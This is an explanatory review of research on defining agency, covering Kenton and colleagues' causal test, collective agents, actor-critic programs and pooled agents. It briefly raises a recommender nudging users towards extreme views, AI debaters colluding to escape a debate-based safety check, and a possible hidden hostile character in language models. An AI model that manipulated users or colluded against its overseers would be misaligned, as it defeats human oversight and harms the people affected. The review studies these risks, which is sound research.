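Arghal and colleagues separated goals from abilities in a different way, by judging each move against the map of the maze that the model seemed to use. They took the rough map that their probes had recovered and worked out which moves would be optimal if it were accurate. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on this map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze. They infer that many of the failures came from an inaccurate map and not from the lack of a goal.

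The 57.9% is hard to interpret without knowing how often a wrong map would make a mistaken move look right by chance. This could happen often in an open grid, where two of the four moves usually bring you closer to the goal, but less often in a maze with a single route, where usually only one does. The map explained the largest share of mistakes, 88.4%, in the most open grids where the model made any mistakes, and the smallest, 37.4%, in the single-route mazes.

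Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's moves by activation patching, replacing its activations with those from a maze where the model or the goal was in a different place. This worked only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, and only at the words describing the maze or just before the model's answer. Patching single layers at the points where they had decoded the map had no effect. So although they can predict many of the model's mistakes from the decoded map, they haven't shown that the model uses this map to choose its moves.

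## Judging agency by how a system would respond to a changed world

Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would charge something else if it learned that its customers had changed. The definition excludes a rock that happens to block a pipe, since the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

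This approach takes from Dennett the idea that agents act for reasons. A firm charges its price because of the effects it expects the price to have, while a rock's size has no such explanation.

### Ordinary variables and mechanism variables

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It aims left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability 0.75 it lands where it aimed, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise, and the mouse chooses without seeing it. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0.

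Three variables describe what happens: D is the direction the mouse chooses, X is where it lands, and U is whether it gets the cheese. D affects X, and X affects U, so the causal graph is D → X → U. Nothing in this graph marks the mouse as an agent, since we could draw the same graph for three dominoes falling in a row.

Kenton and colleagues therefore give each ordinary variable a mechanism variable, which sets how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for X is the chance that the mouse lands where it aimed, here 0.75. The mechanism for U is the chance that the cheese is on the right, here 0.9. The mechanism for D is the mouse's policy.

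Changing a variable is different from changing its mechanism. Suppose the mouse plays thousands of rounds and can learn only from earlier ones. If an experimenter picks the mouse up and puts it on the left in a single round, X changes in that round, but the mouse couldn't have prepared for this, so its policy stays the same. If the experimenter changes the ice for every round, the mechanism for X changes, and the mouse can learn about the change. We measure the policy by watching many rounds after the mouse has finished learning.

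Let p be the chance of landing where the mouse aims and q the chance that the cheese is on the right. A mouse that aims right gets the cheese with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

| p | q | Chance of cheese, aiming right | Chance of cheese, aiming left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
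| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

A mouse that learns to make the best choice changes its policy when we change either p or q alone, so its policy depends on the mechanisms for both X and U.

The general procedure for finding such links is to take two variables, hold all the others fixed, vary one of the pair and see whether the other changes. The mouse example has six variables, counting mechanisms, and so 30 possible links. Experiments would reveal seven of them: D → X, X → U, a link from each mechanism to its own variable, and links from the mechanisms for X and U to the policy. In an online discussion of the paper, Kenton estimated that the work grows with the square of the number of variables, but that seems to count only the pairs. For each pair, the procedure as written may also have to try every combination of settings for the other variables, and the number of combinations grows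 exponentially.

The links into the policy distinguish the mouse from the dominoes. Most mechanisms in nature don't respond to one another. For example, altitude affects air temperature in the same way in a flat country as in a mountainous one. Moving the cheese doesn't make the ice rougher, but it does change the mouse's policy, even though the cheese comes later in the chain of events.

### Telling goals from means

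The mouse's policy responds to the ice only because the ice affects its chance of getting the cheese. An experimenter can show this by removing that effect. Suppose the mouse learns that a coin toss now decides whether it gets the cheese, wherever the mouse lands. Its chance is then always 1/2, so it has no reason to respond to further changes in the ice.

Kenton and colleagues call a link between mechanisms a terminal edge if it passes two tests. First, the policy must still respond to changes in a variable's mechanism when that variable no longer affects anything else. Second, the response must stop when the system's own action no longer has any effects. The link from the ice to the policy fails the first test, because the response stops when landing on a square no longer affects getting cheese. The link from the cheese to the policy passes both. It passes the first because getting the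 cheese already affects nothing else in the model, so the test changes nothing. It passes the second because the mouse stops responding to where the cheese is likely to be if a machine drops the mouse on a random square whatever it chooses.

We label a variable a decision if a terminal edge leads into its mechanism, and a utility if one leads out of it. The mouse's choice D is therefore a decision, and the cheese variable U is a utility. The mouse's position X is neither, since the mouse cares about it only as a means to the cheese.

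Requiring the response to stop when the action has no effects excludes things that respond for other reasons. If we reshape the valley a ball rolls in, the ball comes to rest somewhere else, but it would do so whether or not its resting place affected anything.

Something similar could help interpret the language model that Arghal and colleagues tested in mazes. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model always collected the key and reached the goal. In mazes with no door, the key was useless for reaching the goal, but it still influenced the model's moves. If the model followed the key when somebody moved it, the terminal-edge test would suggest that the model wanted the key for its own sake. But the test assumes that the model understands that the key has become useless. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in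 games.

Links between mechanisms can also reveal influence that is missing from an ordinary causal graph. A content recommender may nudge people towards extreme views because this makes their clicks easier to predict. Earlier researchers proposed rewarding the system for the clicks that a model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. Changing the user's opinions then has no effect on the reward in the ordinary graph. But developers usually train the click model on past data. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the data would change, which would change the click model and then the system's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the system may still be influencing people in a goal-directed way, depending on how its developers obtained the click model.

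### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct graph, including which decisions and utilities belong to the same agent, if five assumptions hold:

- Each agent has decisions that affect its own utilities and are connected through them, and no two agents share a utility variable.
- However the experimenter changes the mechanisms, every agent chooses optimally in every situation, given the other agents' policies.
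- If several policies are equally good, an agent always settles the tie in the same way.
- Terminal edges lead only into the mechanisms of decisions.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

The rule about ties is mild. Without it, a mouse with no reason to prefer either side might happen to switch sides just as we moved the cheese, and we would mistake the switch for a response to the move.

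Kenton and colleagues consider the assumption about separate utilities the most restrictive. For instance, if a person and a robot assistant share a goal, the procedure treats them as one agent. It also fails to detect an agent whose choices affect its own utility only because others know its policy, as when a shop's policy of banning thieves deters theft.

The assumptions about optimal choice and unlimited experiments seem at least as demanding. People often choose badly, especially after an unfamiliar change. A programmer can make a simulated floor do anything, but nobody can dictate how real customers respond to prices.

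Weaker conditions than these are enough to detect an agent. The procedure will find a decision if the model includes something the system cares about, or a step towards it, that matters enough to shape the system's behaviour. The experimenter must also be able to make a change that alters the best policy, and the system must be able to respond to that change. A mouse that chose the better side only 90% of the time could still be detected as an agent. But under these weaker conditions the procedure may also report agents that don't exist.

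Assuming that only decisions have incoming terminal edges is close to assuming the definition. The proof relies on this assumption to show that the procedure never labels anything else a decision. So the theorem shows that the experiments recover the labels when agents are the only things that adapt in this way, but it can't show that everything that adapts in this way should be called an agent.

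### Testing the altered mice

The planning mouse and its three altered versions can see the cheese before they move, so we can test them by changing the floor. On the new floor, a step to the left or right carries the mouse in the opposite direction. We also update the map that each planner uses to predict where a step leads.

| Version | Normal floor | Altered floor | Policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
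| Original | steps towards the cheese | steps away from the cheese | yes |
| Plan discarded | steps left | steps left | no |
| Direction reversed | steps away from the cheese | steps towards the cheese | yes |
| Choices copied into a table | steps towards the cheese | steps towards the cheese | no |

The original mouse gets the cheese on both floors. In the mouse that discards its plans, the planner produces a new plan for the altered floor, but the mouse still goes left. It isn't an agent by this definition, even though it contains everything the original does.

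The mouse with the crossed wire misses the cheese on both floors, but its policy changes, so the procedure classifies it as an agent. If its goal is to get the cheese, it never chooses optimally, and the theorem doesn't guarantee this classification. The classification still seems reasonable, because the mouse is trying to get the cheese and is wrong only about its own wiring. If it learned by trial and error, like the mouse on ice, it would probably discover the crossed wire and stop missing.

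The procedure can't distinguish this mouse from a normally wired one that avoids cheese, because a terminal edge shows which variable matters to a system but not whether the system wants more or less of it. Jørgensen and colleagues handle this by treating a utility as a function of the variables instead of as a variable in the graph. Two agents can then care about the same variable, such as the number of bicycles in the world, while one wants more and the other wants fewer.

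The mouse with the copied table makes the same moves as the original on the normal floor, and MEG gives both the same score, but only the original adapts to the altered floor. The causal test also excludes the version of the table that stores a score for each move and picks the move with the highest score. This version meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser, and changing its scores changes its moves, but the scores stay the same when the floor is altered, so the mouse keeps making the same moves.

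The result for the table depends, though, on whether we count the process that made it as part of the system. The table alone doesn't adapt, but it does when that process is included. The programmer copied the entries from the original mouse, and if the copying had happened after the floor changed, every entry would have been the opposite.

### Whether to include the makers

Kenton and colleagues likewise conclude that a thermostat whose heater someone has turned into a cooler isn't an agent by itself, but that the thermostat together with its design process is. They also say that a policy learned from rewards and then frozen usually isn't an agent, but that its training process is, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy.

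Kenton and colleagues often prefer to include the creation process, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it. In a comment on their online summary, Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers. He contrasted this with "proper agents", such as people, who can adapt without evolving again.

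Inherited agency lets many things back in that we might want to exclude. A bottle cap would have a different shape if bottles had different necks, and a liver would work differently if humans had evolved to eat other food. Even the rock in the pipe qualifies if a plumber chose it for its size. The definition still isn't trivial, because nobody would have adapted a rock that a flood washed into the pipe. But it no longer distinguishes an agent from something an agent made. Roman Leventov, in a comment on Kenton and colleagues' paper, adds that most readers think of agents as physical systems and would find it odd to count a device together with its history as an agent.

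Whether to include a system's makers in the test depends on what we want to know. Suppose developers block the route a frozen AI system has been using to reach some result, and want to know whether it will find another. They should test the system alone, because training is over and can't help it adapt. If they want to know what goal the training favoured, they could retrain copies in altered environments and compare the learned policies.

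Even a frozen system may adapt if it can take in information about the change. Miehling and colleagues point out that a language model adjusts its responses to the conversation so far without any change to its parameters. We could tell a model in its prompt that a command now does the opposite of what it did before, and see whether it stops using the command. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) applies a similar idea to longer tasks, studying whether AI agents revise their strategy when an assumption about their environment turns out to be false while they are working. A failure to adapt would be hard to interpret, because an agent may pursue its goal but not notice the change.

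### Why adding parts does not make everything an agent

We can rewrite any objective to include curiosity, but a system that maximises it will respond to changes in the world exactly as before. A mouse that values every room at 5 has no reason to move when the rooms become more or less surprising, even if its programmer writes the 5 as curiosity plus empowerment plus a remainder that cancels them. Adding a planner doesn't change the mouse's responses either if the mouse discards the plans.

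Tailor-made rewards fail for a related reason. A reward for stepping left makes "always step left" the best policy on every floor, so it explains the mouse's behaviour without predicting any response to a change in the floor. The rock, the dominoes and the mouse that always goes left therefore don't qualify as agents, although each is optimal for some utility.

Jørgensen and colleagues require a non-trivial agent to behave differently in at least two settings, but this wouldn't be enough on its own. Every policy is optimal under a constant utility, so anything that behaved differently in two settings would qualify. This would include the recommendation system's click model, which changes when its developers retrain it on new data. The terminal-edge test excludes the click model because retraining would change it even if its predictions had no effect on anything.

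The case is harder when an agent is inside something larger, such as a chess computer in a building. If the rules of chess changed, a computer that knew the new rules would play differently, but the building would stay where it is. The computer's move is therefore a decision, unlike the building's position. But the procedure labels variables rather than physical objects, so it doesn't determine whether the move belongs to the computer or to the whole building.

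### What the modeller still has to choose

The labels depend on which variables the model includes. If we leave the cheese out of the model of the mouse on ice, the mouse's position is the last variable in the chain. The mouse still responds to changes in the ice, so the procedure labels its position as a utility, and the mouse appears to want to be on the right.

Kenton and colleagues give a similar example with three variables: the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. When all three are included, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the utility. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because its makers would have produced a different one for a different temperature scale. If we leave out the readings, the thermometer becomes the utility. Each description is reasonable, since somebody did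 make the thermometer to get correct readings and chose the blueprint to get a certain thermometer.

Abel and colleagues use this dependence on variables to argue that whether a system is the source of its own actions is relative to a frame. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, acknowledge the dependence when they say their algorithm finds agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". Kenton expects that merging variables into coarser ones will usually not affect whether the algorithm finds any agents, but merging can change how many it finds, as it does for a learning system made up of an actor and a critic.

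The modeller also has to label by hand which variables are mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues count this as a weakness of the method. Carey made a similar objection, and concluded that the definition shows how hard it is to identify agents more than how to identify them.

Everitt answered that repeated interactions provide a natural division. The events within a round are the ordinary variables, and whatever stays the same from round to round is the mechanism. In the paper's example, a program repeatedly chooses an arm of a slot machine and receives a reward. Its policy in the second round depends on the arm it chose in the first round and on the reward it received, which depends on the machine's odds. If we leave the first round's events out of the graph, the odds affect the second-round policy directly. Merging the odds from both rounds into one variable and the policies into another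 then gives a link from the odds to the policy.

This method works for a mouse or a slot-machine program that learns gradually. Leventov objects that a person, or any other agent that can reflect on its plans, may change its policy after a single event in the middle of a round, and that other agents may take this into account. Events in the round would then affect the mechanisms, contrary to the method's assumption. Leventov also argues that if we can't change a mechanism and can observe it only through its ordinary variable, the modeller has in effect made it up. Kenton and colleagues themselves advise modellers to include only variables and mechanisms that they know how to measure and change.

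In the same discussion, Everitt said that the method is mainly useful for making arguments about agents precise, and that the experiments mainly need to be possible in principle. That is enough to give the definition a clear meaning, but developers who want to test a real system would still need a practical way to choose the variables and change the mechanisms.

These choices leave room for disagreement, but they don't make the definition trivial as long as we fix them before testing and apply them to every system. If we could include the makers for one system and leave them out for another, or redraw the variables after seeing the results, we could classify many systems as either agents or non-agents.

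### Degrees of adaptation

MacDermott and colleagues point out that the causal test gives only a yes or no. A mouse that corrects its aim after two slips gets the same result as one that needs ten thousand. In a separate post on agency and causality, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues suggest several ways to measure how well a system adapts.

Systems differ in how quickly they adapt. A person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow warmer fur. Systems also differ in how they adapt, and a classification based on Dennett's separates adaptation by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. On this classification, language models would belong to the last group, because a model learns a great deal from people in training and can learn some things from its prompt.

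Another measure is effectiveness, or how much of the possible reward the system obtains after a change. Suppose the ice changes so that the mouse lands where it aims only a quarter of the time, with the cheese still on the right with probability 0.9. A mouse that now always aims left gets the cheese 70% of the time, which is the best possible rate. A mouse that keeps aiming right gets it 30% of the time, 40 percentage points below the best. A mouse that aims left in three quarters of the rounds gets it 60% of the time, 10 points below the best.

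We can also count the kinds of change a system adapts to. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues call a system robust if it adapts to many changes in its environment, and retargetable if it adapts to many changes in what is valuable.

Miehling and colleagues instead grade systems by how they adapt. At the lowest level, a language model or a self-driving car adjusts to its current context. A robotic gripper can go further and update its own parameters, for example when one of its fingers becomes less responsive. People can also recognise that their whole approach is wrong and replace it.

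These measures can give different results. One mouse might respond at once whenever we move the cheese but never learn to allow for the ice, while another might eventually adjust to both but need thousands of rounds each time.

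## When agents are combined into larger systems

A crowd in a shopping centre consists of people with goals, but we wouldn't expect the crowd itself to have one. A company also consists of people, and we can often predict what it will do by assuming it wants to make a profit. A definition by components counts both as agents if even one member qualifies. The causal test identifies agents among the variables of a given model, so its result depends on whether the model describes the people or the company.

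In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit suggests asking whether it is useful to model a collective as an agent, much as Dennett did for single systems. Jørgensen and colleagues formalize this idea mathematically. They worry that several simple AI systems could accidentally form a collective agent with goals that none of them has. For example, some safety proposals have AI systems debate each other, which helps only if the debaters are real opponents. If they colluded, they might act as one agent with an aim other than arguing truthfully.

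### When a simpler model is faithful

Jørgensen and colleagues call a variable an agent with a given utility if its policy is a best response in every setting of the other mechanisms, meaning no other policy would earn a higher expected utility there. Every policy is a best response under a constant utility, so they also require a non-trivial agent's policy to differ between at least two settings. This condition compares whole policies rather than single moves, so a mouse with a fixed table of moves fails and the mouse on ice passes.

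To find out whether a group is an agent, we compare a low-level model of its members with a high-level model in which the group makes a single decision. Each high-level variable stands for one or more low-level variables, and no two high-level variables share a low-level one. We also need one rule for translating values and another for translating changes in mechanisms. We can then predict the effect of a change either by making it in the low-level model and translating the resulting values, or by translating the change and making it in the high-level model. The high-level model is faithful if both methods give the same probabilities for every change that the rules can translate, including no change at all. It is strongly faithful if, in addition, every setting of the high-level mechanisms corresponds to something we could do in the low-level model.

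A shared goal doesn't guarantee that a group passes this test. Suppose two mice are harnessed to a cart, and both want it to collect as many crumbs as possible. It collects one crumb if both pull left, two if both pull right, and none if they pull in different directions. If both are pulling left, neither can improve matters by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent that controlled both mice would always pull right, so a model with one agent leaves out something that can really happen. Jørgensen and colleagues, who give this example in abstract form, add that the result depends on how the members reason. If each mouse assumed that the other would adapt to its choice, both would pull right, and the model with one agent would be faithful. (If several combinations were equally good, the mice would still need a way to agree on one.)

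Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group isn't a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold. First, every part of the group has a fixed mechanism, so no change elsewhere alters any part's policy. Second, the high-level model is strongly faithful. Third, the high-level model keeps every distinction between the values of the variables that directly influence the group. Under these conditions, we could produce any two high-level settings by making changes at the low level, and the parts would respond to their inputs in the same way in both, so the group's policy is the same in both.

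The condition about distinctions is necessary. For example, a mouse's table might send it left for white cheese and right for yellow cheese, while a high-level model records only that there is cheese. If the shop switches from white cheese to yellow, the mouse appears in the model to change its policy, although its table has not changed.

Combining any number of stones or tables of moves can't produce a non-trivial agent, as long as the high-level model preserves the differences between their inputs. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like this could provide assurance about AI debates. But debaters that adapt to each other, through training or through what they read, don't have fixed mechanisms, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

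### An actor, a critic and a goal that neither has

A group can also have a goal that none of its members has. An actor-critic program, a common design in reinforcement learning, contains a critic that predicts the reward for each action and an actor that uses those predictions to choose actions. In the version that Kenton and colleagues analyse, the actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's utility is minus the squared difference between that prediction and the actual reward. The actor's goal is therefore a high prediction and the critic's goal is an accurate one, but neither has the goal of getting a high reward.

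Suppose such a program controls a mouse that can turn left or right. Turning left leads to the kitchen with probability 0.2, and turning right with probability 0.7. Otherwise the mouse ends up in the cellar. It finds cheese with probability 0.9 in one of these rooms and 0.1 in the other.

| Room where cheese is likely | Prediction for left | Prediction for right | Actor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
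| Kitchen | 0.26 | 0.66 | right |
| Cellar | 0.74 | 0.34 | left |

If we moved the cheese but held the critic's predictions fixed, the actor would make the same choice. But when the critic can learn, the mouse as a whole turns whichever way makes cheese more likely.

Kenton and colleagues credit Paul Christiano with pointing out that one can reasonably draw the program with the critic as its only agent. The standard analysis of that diagram wrongly implies that the program isn't trying to influence the state of the world or the reward. Their procedure finds two agents, so the analysis for single agents no longer applies. They also drew a simpler diagram with one agent that seeks reward, but didn't justify it. Jørgensen and colleagues justify it by proving that a model containing only the action, the resulting state and the reward is strongly faithful, and that the action in this model is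 always a best response with the reward as its utility.

The proof assumes that the critic predicts accurately for both actions, but the critic's utility depends only on its prediction for the action the actor takes. Suppose the cheese is likely to be in the kitchen, and the critic predicts 0.26 for left and 0.1 for right. The actor turns left and the prediction for left is accurate, so neither the actor nor the critic can do better by changing only its own policy. Yet the mouse gets cheese 26% of the time, when turning right would get it cheese 66% of the time. Actor-critic programs usually try unpromising actions now and then, which would expose the mistake.

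Inspecting the two objectives separately would not reveal the whole program's goal. So a definition based on components can miss an agent's goal, and can also classify a shopping centre as an agent.

### Can a country be an agent?

Jørgensen and colleagues also ran a simulation to test how well we can treat countries as agents. It had five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the world total, to differing degrees. Each country votes on how much to pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels from a model in which each country c chooses its pollution q to maximise

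A_c q_c − B_c q_c² − D_c Q²

where Q is the world total. A neural network learned to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences. It trained on 1,000 sets of changes, and the researchers tested it on another 500. As a baseline, they ignored the changes and always predicted the original pollution levels.

They compared three voting rules. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report their preferences, payments make honest reporting their best strategy, and the country adopts the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the country adopts the median of the levels citizens vote for. Under the random dictator rule, one randomly chosen citizen decides. The errors in the table are averaged over the tests and summed across the five countries.

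| Voting rule | Change in error | Error of the baseline | Error of the country model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictator | +9.3% | 4.645 | 5.077 |
| Median | −88.6% | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| VCG | −95.0% | 1.254 | 0.062 |

The VCG result was predictable because the sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as the country's utility function. The country is therefore exactly an agent of the assumed kind, and the remaining error comes from the network's imperfect learning. No similar argument guarantees success for median voting.

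Once someone has drawn the lots, each country does exactly what its dictator wants, so it behaves like an agent every time. The model fails because it can't predict who will be drawn. The random dictator result therefore doesn't show that these countries lack goals.

Even the successes are weaker evidence of agency than they seem. In equilibrium, each country's pollution satisfies A_c = 2(B_c q_c + D_c Q). So for any five pollution levels, we can choose five values of A that make them an equilibrium. The network could output new values of A after every change, and nothing required a country's preferences to depend only on its own citizens. The country model could therefore match any pollution levels that the changes determine. This is the same problem as with the unrestricted wrapper, but in the rule that translates between the two models.

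A network that predicted pollution directly, without treating countries as agents, might have done just as well, but Jørgensen and colleagues report no such comparison. They present the simulation as a proof of concept. A stricter test would make each country's preferences depend only on its own citizens. The model would then have to predict how a country reacts when preferences change only in other countries.

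Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looks for collectives without assuming any utility function. The method measures information that agents carry jointly, and separates coordination that improves performance from coincidental patterns. Groups of language-model agents played a guessing game with little feedback and no direct communication. When each agent had a persona, the agents developed stable differences. When Riedl also told them to "think about what other agents might do", their contributions complemented one another in pursuit of the goal. Changing the prompts was enough to turn an aggregate into an integrated group, so we couldn't tell which kind a group was from a list of its agents.

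### Why closure can be useful

Some researchers want definitions of agency that are closed under composition, even though closure makes a definition based on components trivial. Kulveit wants a theory in which a group of agents is the same type of mathematical object as its members. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract would not qualify, because a contract isn't an agent. With one type of object at every level, the same mathematics could describe a conflict between a company and its departments, or between a part of an AI system that favours helpfulness and a part that favours harmlessness.

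Cleo Nardo's *Game Theory without Argmax* defines optimisers so that combining them produces another optimiser. An optimiser receives a task, which specifies the payoff from each option, and returns the set of options it might choose. A utility maximiser returns the options with the highest payoff, while a satisficer returns every option at least as good as some fixed one. When several optimisers play a game, a combination of choices is an equilibrium if each player's choice is one it might make given the others' choices. The rule that takes a game and returns its equilibria is also an optimiser, because it takes the payoffs from all the combinations and returns a set of combinations.

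This fails if we define optimisers by utility functions. In the prisoner's dilemma, two utility maximisers both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each by cooperating. Nardo has a stronger example, in which Angelica is looking after her cousin Tommy and each has a cookie. If only Angelica is awake, she steals his cookie. If only Tommy is awake, he causes trouble for both of them. If both are awake or both are asleep, each keeps one cookie. Both being awake is an equilibrium because neither gains by going to sleep, but both being asleep is not, because Angelica could wake up and take Tommy's cookie. The pair may therefore choose one combination over the other even though the outcomes are identical, which no maximiser of a utility over outcomes would do. If we counted being awake as part of the outcome, we could explain the choice with a utility, just as we could explain any route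 by including the logbook in the cellar.

To keep the definition closed under composition, Nardo has to allow optimisers that sometimes return no options. For example, if one player wants two coins to match, the other wants them to differ, and both must choose heads or tails, there is no equilibrium. The definition also covers a stone, which we can describe as returning "stay put" for every task. It is therefore useful for describing interactions, but not for separating agents from other things. When a commenter suggested that the closure result was trivial, Nardo agreed that it was mathematically trivial but said it was a reason to choose this definition. With closure, theorems about groups reduce to theorems about a single optimiser.

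The definition already covered the stone before we applied the equilibrium rule. A class can be closed under one specified operation, such as this rule, and still exclude things. For instance, players whose options don't depend on the task always form a group whose options don't depend on it either, and the class of such players excludes utility maximisers. But if we may add any function to an objective that contains curiosity, we can reach every objective. More generally, a class closed under every operation contains everything, provided it has at least one member.

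A selective definition may also fail to be closed for good reasons. A reviewer of Kulveit's post suggests that a choice shows intent if it is the only best choice under some combination of beliefs and utility. Suppose two players can each choose heads, tails or a coin toss. Tossing is the only best choice for a player who wants to match the other and believes that the other would foil any definite choice. If both toss, each may therefore show intent, but the pair doesn't, because someone who controlled both coins could always do at least as well by choosing a definite combination.

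### When every member gains

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, fix one rule for combining agents and ask when every member benefits. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, in which outcomes it favours are more probable. The utility of an outcome to agent i is log P_i, the logarithm of the probability that the agent gives it. They choose this because language models train to maximise the log probability of text. To combine agents, they add up these utilities with weights β_i and convert the total back into probabilities, which gives the logarithmic pool

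P ∝ P_1^β_1 × P_2^β_2 × … × P_n^β_n

A member gains if its average utility is higher under the pool than under its own distribution. Suppose two mice both strongly favour cheese, but one prefers crumbs to seeds and the other seeds to crumbs. The table uses equal weights and natural logarithms.

| Distribution | Cheese | Crumbs | Seeds | Average utility, crumb lover | Average utility, seed lover |
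|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crumb lover's own | 90% | 9% | 1% | −0.36 | −0.53 |
| Seed lover's own | 90% | 1% | 9% | −0.53 | −0.36 |
| Ordinary average | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Logarithmic pool | 93.8% | 3.1% | 3.1% | −0.32 | −0.32 |

Both mice gain from the logarithmic pool because it makes cheese, their shared favourite, more likely. This depends on the utility's odd implication that each mouse would be happiest getting cheese every time, rather than getting outcomes that followed its own distribution.

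Lee and colleagues prove that a pool can make every member better off only if there are at least three outcomes. With two outcomes, the pool lies between the members' distributions. If one mouse gives cheese a probability of 90% and the other gives it 60%, the pool gives it a probability in between, so the first mouse is worse off. They also prove that an ordinary weighted average can never benefit some members without harming others. They compare it to a random dictator because it is equivalent to choosing one member by lot and following that member's distribution.

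Pooling alone tells us almost nothing about what a system contains. If P is the system's distribution and P_1 is any component we like, we can choose

P_2 ∝ P²/P_1

and the two components pool to P with equal weights. Lee and colleagues prove a more general version, in which we can choose several components in advance and add others to make up the difference. We could therefore describe the two mice's pool as a compromise between a mouse that hates cheese and another that loves it even more. This is the same manoeuvre as writing any objective as curiosity plus a remainder.

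Requiring every member to gain makes the definition selective. A member's gain equals its own entropy minus the pool's entropy, minus the divergence between the two distributions. Everyone can gain only if the pool has lower entropy than each member, so the pool can't assign equal probability to all outcomes. Agents whose distributions are small variations on a single one don't form such a group either, and Lee and colleagues prove that some sets of agents can't form one whatever the weights. An agent may also gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses, as when a person benefits from a productive team but the part of them that wants to sleep does not.

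Lee and colleagues apply their theory to reports that training a language model to be helpful can make a hostile character easier to bring out. They prove that if a helpful component gains weight while the model's overall distribution barely changes, either opposing components must gain weight or similar ones must lose it. But they caution that the components in their theory needn't correspond to any identifiable persona or circuit inside a model. To show that a model contained a hostile subagent, an experimenter would have to find something in its activations that influenced what it wrote.
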